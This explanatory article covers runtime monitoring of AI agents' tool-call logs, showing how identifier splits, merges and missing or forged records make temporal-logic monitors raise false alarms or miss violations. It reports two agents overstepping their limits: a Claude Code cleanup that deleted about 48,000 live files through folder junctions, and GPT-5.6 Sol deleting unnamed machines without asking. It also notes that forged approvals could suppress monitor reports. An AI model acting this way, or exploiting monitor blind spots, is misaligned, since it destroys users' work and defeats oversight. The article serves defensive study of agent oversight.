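# Entity identity and provenance in trace-based specifications of AI agents

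## How a first-order monitor follows objects through a trace

A trace-based specification is a set of rules about the record of what a system did. For an AI agent, a language model that acts by calling tools, the record is usually a log of tool calls, such as opening a file, starting a process, renting a virtual machine or sending a message. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks such records against formal rules, and a monitor is the program that checks them. This approach suits agents because it doesn't require access to their internals. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, recommend it for systems of autonomous agents whose internal specifications are unknown or inaccessible, which makes them hard to test or model-check before deployment.

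Many rules that people want to impose on agents concern particular objects, such as a given machine or file. To check these rules, a monitor has to determine when two log entries concern the same object (its identity) and where that object came from (its provenance). The log contains identifiers, such as a path, a process number or a resource ID, rather than the objects themselves, so any conclusion about an object has to come from those values.

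### Events, traces and verdicts

An event is one logged action with its data values. For example, created(a, m1) records that agent a created machine m1. A trace is a time-ordered sequence of events. The monitor reads it live while the agent works (online monitoring) or afterwards from a stored log (offline monitoring). Each position in a trace has a time-stamp and may hold several events, but in the examples below each position holds one.

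The monitor outputs a verdict. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, define a property as a function that assigns every trace to a category, commonly "violated", "satisfied" or "don't know". Monitors need the last category because a running agent's trace is unfinished, and a rule that looks violated now may still be satisfied later. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, make this distinction exact by defining a bad prefix as a finite trace whose every possible continuation violates the rule. A monitor that reports a violation only on a bad prefix never has to withdraw the report.

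### Why agents need quantified rules

Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to a list of propositions, each true or false at every position in the trace. Whoever writes the rules fixes this list before the run. But a coding agent creates files, processes, machines and subagents (further agents that take over part of the task) during the run. The operating system or the cloud provider often picks their identifiers at the moment of creation, so nobody can write a proposition for each of them in advance.

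Leaving out the identifiers does not work either. Suppose the rule is that an agent may delete only what it created, and the agent creates m1 and m2, then deletes m1 and m9. A propositional monitor reads "create, create, delete, delete", finds a creation before each deletion, and reports no violation, although the agent never created m9. Gianola and colleagues name this as a key limitation of many monitoring approaches, because propositional rules cannot express properties of structured data, which agents constantly handle in business tasks.

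A first-order rule has variables and quantifiers, so one sentence beginning "for every machine m" covers machines that do not exist yet. In the logic of Bauer and colleagues, a quantifier ranges only over objects that appear in the trace. The logic therefore cannot express some policies, such as their example of a rule about all phone numbers that are not in a contact list, but the monitor does not have to try every value in an infinite domain. It also means that the monitor never checks an object that no event mentions.

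### Four rules for a coding agent

The running example is a coding agent, a, with access to a company's cloud account. Four rules apply to it.

- P1: every machine it deletes is one it created earlier.
- P2: at task end, it has deleted every machine it created.
- P3: at most three of its machines are alive at once.
- P4: it never sends outside the company a file that earlier received the mark "secret".

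Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can state all four rules, though P3 needs an extension for counting. MFOTL combines "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) over data values with temporal operators that may carry time bounds. The rules need three of these operators. ALWAYS φ requires φ to hold at every position. ONCE φ holds at position i if φ held at some position j ≤ i. The formula φ SINCE ψ holds at position i if ψ held at some position j ≤ i and φ held at every position after j, up to and including i. A bound on ONCE or SINCE, such as [0,3], also requires the time elapsed between j and i to lie in that interval. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

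It helps to define first when a machine counts as alive:

```
alive(m)  :=  ¬deleted(a,m) SINCE created(a,m)

P1   ALWAYS ∀m. deleted(a,m) → ONCE created(a,m)
P2   ALWAYS ∀m. end → ¬alive(m)
P3   ALWAYS ∀n. (n ← CNT(m) alive(m)) → n ≤ 3
P4   ALWAYS ∀f. sent(a,f) → ¬ONCE secret(f)
```

The event end occurs when the task ends, secret(f) records that file f was marked secret, and sent(a,f) records that the agent sent f to an outside address. In P3, CNT counts the distinct identifiers m for which alive(m) holds. Because alive(m) takes into account only the agent's own deletions, it still holds in P2 and P3 after a human operator removes machine m.

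### Two of the rules, run by hand

An example trace is created(a,m1), created(a,m2), deleted(a,m1), deleted(a,m9), end. To check P1, the monitor has to keep every value of m for which ONCE created(a,m) holds. To check P2, it keeps every value of m for which alive(m) holds. It stores each value as a binding, which is an assignment of a value to the variable m.

| Event | Bindings kept for P1 (created so far) | Bindings kept for P2 (alive) | Report |
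|---|---|---|---|
| created(a,m1) | m1 | m1 | none |
| created(a,m2) | m1, m2 | m1, m2 | none |
| deleted(a,m1) | m1, m2 | m2 | none |
| deleted(a,m9) | m1, m2 | m2 | P1 violated, m = m9 |
| end | m1, m2 | m2 | P2 violated, m = m2 |

At the third event the monitor looks up m1 in the first column of bindings, finds it, and accepts the deletion. At the fourth it looks up m9 and finds nothing. It can report a violation of P1 immediately, because P1 concerns only the past and no later event can supply an earlier creation. The first four events are therefore a bad prefix. Through the fourth event the agent could still delete m2 and comply with P2, so the monitor has nothing to report about m2 until end arrives. P3 holds throughout, since the alive column never has more than two entries, and the trace has no file events for P4 to apply to.

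Some violations become inevitable well before they are visible in this way. Gianola and colleagues describe an agent that must always hold the cheapest concert ticket on offer, and a rule that it should end up with a particular 100-euro ticket. Once the agent holds a cheaper one, the rule can no longer be satisfied. An anticipatory monitor, which reasons about all possible continuations, would report the violation at that point, whereas a monitor that checks only the events so far would report it only at the end of the trace. Gianola and colleagues class existing MFOTL monitoring as non-anticipatory. The difference does not matter for P1 to P4 on the trace above.

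### MonPoly: tables of satisfying values

The hand method is close to what MonPoly does. MonPoly is the best-known monitor for MFOTL, and its developers describe its workings and its successors in Basin, Krstić and colleagues, *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*. The tool first negates the rule, so that it searches for violations directly. For P1 the search formula is

```
deleted(a,m) ∧ ¬ONCE created(a,m)
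```

where ∧ means "and". MonPoly treats this formula as a tree. Each leaf is a type of event, each inner node is an operation on tables, and each table lists the values that satisfy the part of the formula below it. At every position in the trace the new events fill the leaves, and the tool evaluates the tree from the bottom up. The table at the root holds the bindings that violate the rule. Most nodes start afresh each time, but the temporal ones keep a table from one position to the next.

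Basin and colleagues work through a rule that has the same form as P1 but also requires the earlier event to have occurred at most three time units before. If we substitute P1's events and advance the clock by one per event, their six steps are as follows when deleted(a,m9) arrives at time 4.

1. Collect the machines that the agent creates at this position. There are none.
2. Update the stored table, which pairs each machine with the time of its latest creation. Remove pairs that have become too old and pairs for machines created again just now, then add the new creations. The table stays at (1, m1) and (2, m2).
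3. Read off the machines in that table: m1 and m2.
4. Collect the machines that the agent deletes at this position: m9.
5. Remove from the result of step 4 everything in the result of step 3. This leaves m9.
6. Since the remainder is not empty, report a violation at this position, with m = m9.

P1 has no time limit, so step 2 never discards anything because of its age. If the rule required a creation at most one time unit before the deletion, the monitor would have discarded the pair (1, m1) by time 3, and it would have reported the deletion of m1 as well.

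Step 5 is a simple case of an anti-join, a database operation that keeps the rows of one table that have no match in a second table, where a match is a row with equal values in the shared columns. The monitor therefore produces a report for P1 when it finds no match. P4's search formula, sent(a,f) ∧ ONCE secret(f), requires a natural join, which combines the rows that match, so the monitor produces a report for P4 when it finds one.

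The table method requires every table to be finite, which rules out a search formula such as ¬created(a,m) standing alone, because infinitely many identifiers satisfy it. In P1 the deletion event limits the candidates for m, so the table stays finite. MonPoly accepts only formulas whose syntax guarantees such a limit, and it requires a time bound on any operator that refers to the future. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) prefers MonPoly to DejaVu, another first-order monitor, because MonPoly handles future as well as past operators. The paper also lists a disadvantage of MonPoly, which is that it sometimes rejects a rule as not monitorable for reasons that are hard to find.

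Memory use is the other problem. The table for P2 shrinks when the agent deletes a machine, but the one for P1 only grows. Basin and colleagues point out that a formula of the form ONCE p(x) can require memory proportional to the whole trace so far, and Bauer and colleagues discuss formulas for which growth is unavoidable whatever the monitoring method. This growth matters in practice for an agent that runs for weeks and touches many thousands of files, and it tempts an operator to add time limits to rules that were written without them.

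### Parametric slicing: one small trace per object

The second main method divides the trace first and checks afterwards. Roşu and Chen attach to each event a partial assignment of values to parameters. With the single parameter m, created(a,m1) carries the assignment m = m1, and end carries none. The slice of a trace for a given assignment results from two operations on each event in turn:

- keep the event if every parameter that it sets has the same value in the given assignment, and drop it otherwise;
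- delete the parameter values from the events that remain.

The example trace yields three slices, and end belongs to all of them because it sets no parameter.

| Slice | Events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | created deleted end | match |
| m2 | created end | fail, at end |
| m9 | deleted end | fail, at deleted |

The slices no longer contain identifiers, so an ordinary propositional monitor can check each one against the pattern (created deleted)\* end, where the star allows zero or more repetitions. The slice for m9 fails at its first event because no continuation of "deleted" fits the pattern. The verdict for the m2 slice is "don't know" until end arrives. The reports therefore come at the same moments as in the hand calculation. The pattern is slightly stricter than P1 because it also rejects a second deletion of m1, which P1 accepts after a single creation.

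Roşu and Chen use similar examples. In one, a procedure must release every resource it acquires, and their monitor reports the resource r2 at the first end event where it is still unreleased. In another, a server must authenticate each key before use, and the monitor reports the unauthenticated key k2 at its first use. Their algorithm reads the trace once, sending each event to the slices it belongs to, instead of rereading the trace for every object.

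With several parameters, the monitor has a slice for each relevant combination of objects. Suppose agent a starts subagent b, and b creates machine m1. The first event sets the parent to a and the subagent to b; the second sets the subagent to b and the machine to m1. Roşu and Chen call these two assignments compatible because they give the same value to the one parameter they share. The monitor can then combine them into a slice for a, b and m1, and use it to check a rule about what an agent's subagents create.

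P3 shows a limit of the method. Parameters appear only in front of the whole property, and the slice for one machine contains no creation or deletion of any other, so no slice can be used to tell that four machines are alive. One workaround is to remove m from the parameters and slice by agent, with a counter that goes up at each creation and down at each deletion. But this counts events rather than live machines. On the example trace, the counter would read 0 after the deletion of m9, while m2 is still running.

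### Both methods match by equality

MonPoly and parametric slicing both connect two events by checking whether their shared values are equal. In a join, two rows combine if the values in their shared columns are equal, and in slicing, two assignments are compatible if they agree on every shared parameter. An MFOTL rule can also compare values by size or test a string against a text pattern, but a variable that occurs in two events must have the same value in both. If the log has m1 in the creation event and M1 in the deletion event, P1 yields a violation.

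Basin and colleagues take the values to be integers, strings and floating-point numbers from one infinite domain, and do not model objects separately from these values. Their variants of MonPoly do the same. HashMon, for example, can save memory by replacing long strings with short randomized hashes and comparing the hashes, so it would treat two different strings with the same hash as the same string.

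In the programs for which Roşu and Chen designed their method, equal values are good evidence that two events involve the same object. Their standard case is a Java program, where the value in an event is a reference to an object in memory and the Java runtime keeps different objects distinct. In an agent's log, the value is a string written by a tool, operating system or cloud provider, and whether equal strings refer to the same object depends on conditions that neither algorithm checks.

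### Agent-C and the rules that agent monitors use now

Agent monitors have adopted this machinery, including the equality test. The most fully described example is Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025). *AgentLTL* (2026) and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) have since addressed the same subject. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through an unmodified MonPoly.

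Agent-C has five rule forms: Forall and Exists constrain single calls, while Before, After and Seq relate two calls. One of Kamath and colleagues' examples requires that the agent open a file before reading it:

```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

Agent-C uses the test f1 == f2 where MFOTL uses a shared variable. Each event in Agent-C consists of the tool's name, the call's arguments, some values that Agent-C reads from the tool's state just before the call, and the tool's output. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and passes both to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can be true together. Agent-C enforces the rules as well as monitoring them. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, it discards the call before it runs and has the model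 generate another.

For the coding agent the tool's output is the important part, because a cloud provider usually returns a new machine's identifier as the result of the creation call. P1 fits the Before form:

```
Before(delete_machine(id = x), True, c: create_machine(), output(c) == x)
```

This works if the tool returns the bare identifier and the agent later passes exactly that string. P2 is harder to express. It is naturally an After rule, with the creation first and the deletion second, and Agent-C checks such obligations when the model tries to finish, much as P2 does at end. But Agent-C permits references to outputs only in Before, so an After rule has to connect the two calls through their arguments. This is enough only if the agent, rather than the provider, chooses the machine's name.

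Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of 2025, followed the policies in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks without Agent-C, and in all tasks with it. The share of tasks it completed while following the policies rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline. Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds for the open model Qwen3-32B.

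The perfect score is not very surprising, because Agent-C blocks every call that would break the formal rules and the test then checks the resulting trace for compliance. The more informative result is that blocking did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The benchmark is also an easy test of identifying objects, because each order in the retail agent's database has a number that the agent uses in its calls. Agent-C reads other facts, such as who owns an order, directly from the tool's state, on the stated assumption that no other process modifies that state. This assumption holds for a simulated customer database, but it can fail in a cloud account shared by several agents, scripts and people, where another process can delete or replace a machine between the agent's calls.

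## What the monitor assumes about identifiers, and which verdicts fail without it

P1 to P4 are rules about machines and files, but a monitor applies them to strings. To identify wrong verdicts, we can compare the monitor's reports with the true trace, a hypothetical log of the same run in which every event contains the object itself instead of an identifier. The agent has broken a rule if the true trace violates it. A monitor that reads the ordinary log can raise a false alarm by reporting a violation that the true trace does not contain, or it can miss a violation that appears only in the true trace.

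### The five conditions

X and Y stand for machines, and F and G for files. name(X, i) is the identifier that the event at position i gives for X. If the agent creates X at position 1 and the log entry is created(a,m1), then name(X, 1) = m1. The log is the true trace with every object replaced by its name at that position. The definition includes the position because an object's name may change during the run, and because an object may have two names at once. For example, a file may have two paths, and different events can use different paths.

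The verdicts on P1 to P4 agree with the true trace if the log shows every deletion, secret mark and outgoing file, and also meets five other conditions.

1. An object keeps one identifier: if the events at positions i and j both concern X, then name(X, i) = name(X, j). If this fails, the log contains a split, in which X appears under two or more identifiers.
2. An identifier never denotes two objects: if name(X, i) = name(Y, j), then X and Y are the same object. If this fails, the log contains a merge. The two objects may share the identifier at the same time, or one may take it over after the other is gone.
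3. Every creation appears in the trace.
4. The creator field names the true origin, meaning the agent whose action caused the object to exist, even if another program carried that action out.
5. Nobody can forge a record, so every creation event in the log corresponds to a creation that happened.

Temporal logic assumes the conditions on identity. In the semantics set out in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022), all positions share one fixed set of objects, and a constant refers to the same object at every position. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) likewise defines MFOTL over a fixed set. Artale and colleagues explain that objects therefore do not come into being or vanish over time. In this logic, created(a,m1) is only a relation that holds of m1 at some position, and nothing ties it to the moment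 when m1 begins to exist. If created(a,m1) occurs twice, the semantics has one object with two creation events, even where a cloud provider has given an old name to a new machine.

A constant with a fixed reference excludes merges, but two constants may still refer to the same object. In *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, Gunadi and Tiu (2013) present a monitor that checks calls between apps on Android phones. They explicitly require different constants to refer to different objects, and then treat the constants themselves as the objects. This requirement has some basis, because Android treats each app as a distinct user with a unique user ID. Roşu and Chen, by contrast, explicitly set aside the question of how to obtain the trace.

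Unique names are not enough to determine who caused an action. An Android app that lacks permission to use a service can reach it through a second app that has permission, so the service's immediate caller is not the app that started the request. Gunadi and Tiu's monitor treats a call from app A to app B as the cause of a later call from B to C if the two happen within a short time of each other. They concede that apps working together can get around this. A logging system that records only the immediate caller can put the wrong app in the creator field without anyone having forged the record.

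All of this assumes that events carry an identifier, and often they don't. Kekatos and colleagues looked for object identifiers in three collections of recorded agent behaviour. They found them in 36.4% of runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, and in 34.2% of the attack chains in STAC, which combines individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences. They also found them in 47.3% of R-Judge, a set of agent records with safety labels. A rule like P1 has no identifiers to compare in the other runs.

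### Why renaming alone is harmless

If the two conditions on identity hold, name(X, i) does not depend on the position i, and a single one-to-one function maps objects to identifiers for the whole run. The log is then a consistent renaming of the true trace. This renaming cannot change the verdict on a formula that contains no constants and compares values only by equality.

The proof goes through the ways of building a formula, one at a time. Let h be the renaming.

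- An event formula such as deleted(x,m) holds for certain values before the renaming exactly when it holds for the renamed values afterwards.
- The formula x = y keeps its truth value because h is one-to-one, so h(x) = h(y) exactly when x = y.
- The truth of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ depends only on the truth of their parts, which the renaming leaves alone.
- If some value makes φ true before the renaming, its new name makes φ true afterwards. The converse holds too, because each identifier in the renamed trace comes from exactly one in the original. This settles ∃, and ∀ is the same as ¬∃¬.
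- Temporal operators depend on positions and time-stamps, and h changes neither.

Artale and colleagues' grammar has no equality sign, only shared variables such as m in P1, and for those the first step is enough.

P1 to P4 contain one constant, the agent's name a, so the result applies to them for renamings that leave a unchanged. The count in P3 also stays the same, because a one-to-one renaming preserves the number of distinct identifiers. Parametric slicing illustrates the same point, since its finished slices contain no identifiers.

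A company can therefore replace its resource IDs with pseudonyms before it passes a log to an outside auditor, as long as it always uses the same pseudonym for a resource and never gives two resources the same one. HashMon's hashes are also pseudonyms, and a hash collision merges two strings under one pseudonym.

Some rules depend on the content of an identifier, not just on whether two identifiers are equal. Agent-C compares numbers by size, and Kamath and colleagues also allow relations between strings other than equality. For example, a rule might allow an agent to delete only files whose path begins with /tmp/. Replacing the paths with random strings would make every deletion a violation, because the rule depends on how the path is spelled.

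### What splits and merges do to the four rules

Wrong verdicts therefore come from maps that are not one-to-one and from faulty creation records. The table below follows from the definitions of P1 to P4. Each row assumes that only the named failure occurs and that the agent's own name is correct throughout.

| Failure | P1: delete only what you created | P2: delete everything you created | P3: at most three alive | P4: send nothing secret |
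|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm | missed violation |
| Merge | missed violation | missed violation | missed violation | false alarm |
| Missing creation | false alarm | missed violation | missed violation | no effect |
| Forged creation | missed violation | false alarm | false alarm | no effect |

In the log created(a,m1), deleted(a,m2), end, the identifiers m1 and m2 could refer to two machines or to one. If they refer to two, the agent has deleted a machine it didn't create and left its own running, which violates P1 and P2. If they refer to the same machine, the agent has created it and cleaned it up, as it should. The monitor reports both violations in either case, m2 for P1 and m1 for P2, because the log is the same.

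A merge has the opposite effect and hides violations. If the agent creates machine X, then deletes someone else's machine Y and leaves X running, it violates P1 by deleting Y and P2 by leaving X running. But if both machines appear as m1, the log reads created(a,m1), deleted(a,m1), end, and the monitor reports no violation.

Short logs for the remaining cells follow. To keep them short, the limit in P3 is one machine instead of three.

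| Failure and rule | Log | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, P3 | created(a,m1), deleted(a,m2), created(a,m3) | a created X, deleted X, created Y | false alarm, count is 2 |
| Split, P4 | secret(f1), sent(a,f2) | F received the mark, a sent F | missed violation |
| Merge, P3 | created(a,m1), created(a,m1) | a created X and Y | missed violation, count is 1 |
| Merge, P4 | secret(f1), sent(a,f1) | F received the mark, a sent G | false alarm |
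| Missing creation, P1 | deleted(a,m1) | a created X, deleted X | false alarm |
| Missing creation, P2 | end | a created X and left it running | missed violation |
| Missing creation, P3 | created(a,m2) | a created X and Y | missed violation, count is 1 |
| Forged creation, P1 | created(a,m1), deleted(a,m1) | a deleted Y, which it had not created | missed violation |
| Forged creation, P2 | created(a,m1), end | a created nothing | false alarm |
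| Forged creation, P3 | created(a,m1), created(a,m2) | a created only Y | false alarm, count is 2 |

No cell can contain the opposite error. For example, a split cannot hide a violation of P1. If the agent never created a machine, none of that machine's names occurs in a creation event, so the monitor finds no match for its deletion. A split also cannot lower the count in P3, because every live machine still has a name that occurs in a creation event and in no later deletion. A merge cannot raise that count, because for each identifier counted as live, the machine from its latest creation event is still live, and different identifiers lead to different machines.

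These guarantees no longer hold when a split and a merge occur together. Suppose the agent creates X as m1. An administrator then renames X to m2 and gives the name m1 to Y, and the agent deletes Y and then X. The log is created(a,m1), deleted(a,m1), deleted(a,m2). The monitor wrongly accepts the deletion of Y, which violates P1, and wrongly reports the deletion of X as a violation.

### Missing and false creation records

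Monotonicity explains the two rows on creation records. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) defines a monotone query in the usual way, as one that never changes from true to false when facts are added to the database. The violation conditions of P2 and P3 are monotone with respect to creation events, since an extra creation event can only make more machines look alive. In P1 the creation event is negated, so an extra one can only remove reports. P4 does not mention creation, and the secret mark plays the corresponding role. A missing mark leads to missed violations, and a false mark leads to false alarms.

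A wrong creator field produces one of the same two patterns. If agent a asks a deployment service for a machine and the log has created(service,m1), the creation is missing for rules about a. If another agent works under a's account and its machines appear as a's, this affects the rules as a forged creation would. P2 then requires a to delete a machine that belongs to another agent, and the deletion does not violate P1.

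A rule can flag many benign runs when the trace lacks the record it requires. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues first tested a rule that flags any financial action without an earlier approval. AgentDojo gives the user no turn in which to approve anything, so the rule flagged every financial action and fired in 44.0% of 25 benign runs. They then tried a rule with the same form as P1, which accepts a transfer if the payee already appears in the account records in the trace. Alarms fell to 24.0% of the benign runs, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. By the rule's definition, the remaining alarms concern legitimate payments to payees with no earlier record in the trace. The sample of 25 runs is small, but across 700 benign runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

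The same study contains an accidental case of false records. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, and one keyword, "ack" (for acknowledgements), also matched "slack". As a result, 595 calls to tools for adding or removing Slack users counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later report in its run. Correcting this and one similar mistake raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The error had such a large effect because the rules applied each approval to the whole run rather than to a particular object, which amounts to merging all objects in the run. An attacker who can write to the log can suppress reports in the same way by forging an approval.

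How a monitor handles absence can also be a matter of convention. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) stipulate in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a spatial condition on an object without a known location counts as false, so a record that doesn't yet exist never counts as outside its permitted area. This is sensible because it avoids alarms about records that don't exist. But a monitor cannot distinguish an object that doesn't exist from one that nobody logged, and P2 and P3 treat both as harmless.

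### Homomorphisms, and why P4 goes the other way

P4 is violated when there is a match, whereas P1 is violated when there isn't one. Merges add matches and splits remove them, so they affect P4 in the opposite way from the other rules. A theorem from mathematical logic generalizes this observation into a test.

Merging names in a trace is a homomorphism, which is a map from one structure to another that carries every fact in the first to a fact in the second. A trace is a structure whose elements are positions and identifiers. Suppose that h sends both f1 and f2 to f and leaves everything else unchanged. If sent(a,f2) holds at position 5 of the original trace, then sent(a,f) holds at position 5 of the merged one, and the same goes for every other event.

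P4's violation condition requires positions j ≤ i and a file f such that secret(f) holds at j and sent(a,f) holds at i. This is an existential-positive formula, one built from basic facts using only "and", "or" and "there exists". *Homomorphism Preservation on Quasi-Wide Classes* (2008) calls it an easy exercise to show that homomorphisms preserve the truth of every such formula. For P4, if i, j and f satisfy the condition in the original trace, then i, j and h(f) satisfy it in the merged one. This argument would fail if the condition contained a negation, because h(f) may have acquired events from another file, or an inequality such as f ≠ g, because h may map f and g to the same name.

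For a rule whose violation condition is existential-positive, two guarantees follow:

- If the log contains merges but no splits, it is the image of the true trace under a homomorphism. Every real violation is still visible in the log, and the only possible errors are false alarms.
- If the log contains splits but no merges, the map runs in the opposite direction, from each identifier to the object it denotes, and the true trace is the image of the log. Every reported violation is real, and the only possible errors are missed violations.

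P4 also requires the agent's name to stay the same throughout the log, because that name is a constant. For conditions with constants, *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* restricts the result to homomorphisms that leave those constants unchanged. If the log starts to record agent a under a service account's name, sent(a,f) no longer occurs, and P4 misses the violation even though every file name is correct.

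The theorem also accounts for P1 and P2 if we apply it to compliance instead of violation. Since each position holds one event, a deletion at position i complies with P1 if there are a machine m and a position j ≤ i such that deleted(a,m) holds at i and created(a,m) holds at j. A creation complies with P2 if a deletion of the same machine follows it before the task ends. Both conditions are existential-positive, so merging preserves compliance and can never cause a false alarm on either rule. P3 is different because a violation requires four distinct machines, and merging can make two of them count as one.

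Any formula preserved under every homomorphism is equivalent to an existential-positive one, even if it contains negation. According to *On Logics and Homomorphism Closure* (2021), this converse goes back to Łoś, Tarski and Lyndon in the 1950s, and Rossman later proved it for finite structures, which is the relevant case for logs.

Merging names, however, keeps positions fixed and is a surjective homomorphism, since every identifier in the merged trace comes from one in the original. *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in Circuit Complexity* (2016) states the classical result that surjective homomorphisms preserve every positive formula, including those with "for all". Grahne and Moallemi (2018), in *Universal (and Existential) Nulls*, likewise find that "for all" causes no trouble in databases with unknown values as long as queries contain no negation. Someone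 checking a rule can therefore ignore the quantifiers and look for negations and inequalities, including the implicit negation in "if … then".

### Consequences for writing and repairing rules

For each rule, the author can write down the violation condition and check how a match between two identifiers affects it. If a match counts towards a violation, as with the secret mark, the rule misses violations when one entity has several names. If a match excuses the agent, as a recorded creation does under P1, the rule misses violations when different entities share a name. The author then knows what to require of the logging system. A company that cares most about P4 should worry about files with several paths, while one that cares most about P1 should worry more about names that the provider reuses.

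Writing each condition as a separate rule also helps. The rule "send outside only files that you created and that nobody marked secret" can miss violations under both splits and merges. If its two conditions are separate rules, each has a known direction of error.

The same analysis shows why no single repair policy is safe for all rules. Suppose an operator cannot tell whether m1 and m2 are the same machine, or f1 and f2 the same file. If the operator treats doubtful pairs as the same, any remaining errors are merges, so P4 misses no violations but P1 to P3 may miss some. Treating doubtful pairs as different has the reverse effect, so only P4 may miss violations. Database researchers call the second policy naive evaluation. *Querying Incomplete Data* (Gheerbrant, Libkin and colleagues, 2023) notes that it finds exactly the certain answers for queries of P4's kind but can give wrong answers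 for queries with negation.

Choosing a policy for each rule solves the problem for P1 to P4, though not for a rule with an exception. Suppose the agent may send a secret file if someone has approved that file. The violation condition is

```
sent(a,f) ∧ ONCE secret(f) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(f)
```

If the monitor cannot tell whether f1 and f2 name the same file and treats them as different, it misses a violation in secret(f1), sent(a,f2) when both names refer to F. If it treats them as the same, it misses a violation in secret(f1), approved(f2), sent(a,f1) when the approval was for another file. To catch both violations, it has to treat f1 and f2 as the same when it checks for the secret mark and as different when it checks for the approval. It will then also stop some harmless transfers, and the only way to avoid that is to find out which names refer to the same file.

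## Renamed objects, aliases and reused names

How the underlying system assigns names determines whether a monitor can tell which names refer to the same object. Operating systems, cloud providers and package registries usually give an object both a readable name, which people can change or reuse, and an internal number or code, which they usually can't. Agents mostly work with readable names, so their logs contain those names. P1 to P3 are about machines, but they apply equally well to files, processes and anything else an agent can create and remove, as in the examples below.

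### Files: paths, links and inode numbers

On Linux and macOS, a path such as /work/plan.txt leads to an inode, the record in which the file system keeps a file's size, permissions and location on disk. Each inode has a number that is unique within its file system. Renaming a file changes its path but not its inode, so it produces a split in a log of paths. If the rename falls between the secret mark and the transfer, P4 misses a violation, and if it falls between creation and deletion, P1 raises a false alarm. A monitor can avoid both errors if the log contains every rename, but renaming one folder changes the path of every file inside it.

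Links give a file two paths at once, which is also a split. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode, and neither entry is the original. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the operating system follows when a program opens the link. Hard links also complicate deletion, because deleting one path leaves the file intact under the other. If the log records the removal of one path as the deletion of the file, P2 accepts a cleanup that left the contents on disk, an error that the split alone couldn't cause.

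Symbolic links can also produce merges, because someone can redirect them. If the path /work/current/data leads to the agent's own file when the agent creates it and to a colleague's file when the agent deletes it, P1 misses the violation.

Windows has a similar link for folders, the junction. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told a Claude Code agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One job used a test folder with 614 junctions to the live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. The developer's instruction amounts to the rule "never delete an original file", in which a match counts towards a violation, as in P4. A monitor that compared paths would have missed the violation because the deletions used the test folder's paths. The figures come from the developer's Reddit post,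 which is no longer online.

Logging inode numbers instead of paths handles renames and hard links, but it creates other problems. A file system can give a deleted file's inode number to a new file, so the log merges the two files. Many text editors also save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The document then has a new inode number, and a secret mark attached to the old number no longer applies. Whoever writes a rule therefore has to decide which object it is about. P4 should be about the document, while a rule about disk space would be about the inode.

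### Reused process numbers, cluster names and account names

An operating system numbers each running process and returns to low numbers after it reaches a maximum. Suppose the agent starts a test server as process 4120, the server crashes, and the system later gives 4120 to a colleague's database. If the agent kills process 4120 to clean up, it ends a process that it didn't start, but P1 accepts the action because the log shows the agent creating an earlier process 4120. The shared number merges two objects that existed one after the other. Process numbers can also merge objects that exist at the same time, because each container (an isolated environment for running a program) usually has its own numbering. A log that combines several containers may have many processes with the number 1, and P3 would count them as one.

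Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a cluster of machines, keeps the two kinds of identifier separate. Two objects of the same type can't have the same name at the same time within one namespace, which is a named partition of the cluster, but a new object can take the name of a deleted one. Each object also has a UID, which stays unique over the cluster's lifetime. Kubernetes routinely reuses names. For example, a StatefulSet, which runs numbered copies of a program, replaces a failed copy web-0 with a new copy that has the same name and a different UID. If a log records only names, the two copies appear to be one object. If it also leaves out the namespace, objects with the same name in different namespaces appear to be one object too. Both errors can hide violations of P1 to P3.

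Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar arrangement for user accounts. If an administrator deletes a user and creates another with the same name, the new user gets the same readable address but a different unique ID. When someone grants a user access to a resource, AWS stores the unique ID in the access policy, so a later user with the same name doesn't inherit the access. AWS also assigns an ID to each virtual machine. The machine's readable name is only a label, which two machines can share and anyone with the right permission can change. In a log that uses this label, a renamed machine can appear as two machines (a split), and two machines with the same name can appear as one (a merge).

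A monitor can catch some serious mistakes just by comparing identifiers, if they are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find their names in one namespace, so it chose three other machines without asking. It killed active processes on them and may have destroyed uncommitted work. The two sets of machines had different names, so a monitor with the rule "delete only machines the user named" could have caught the error by checking whether the names matched, provided the log contained the cleanup actions.

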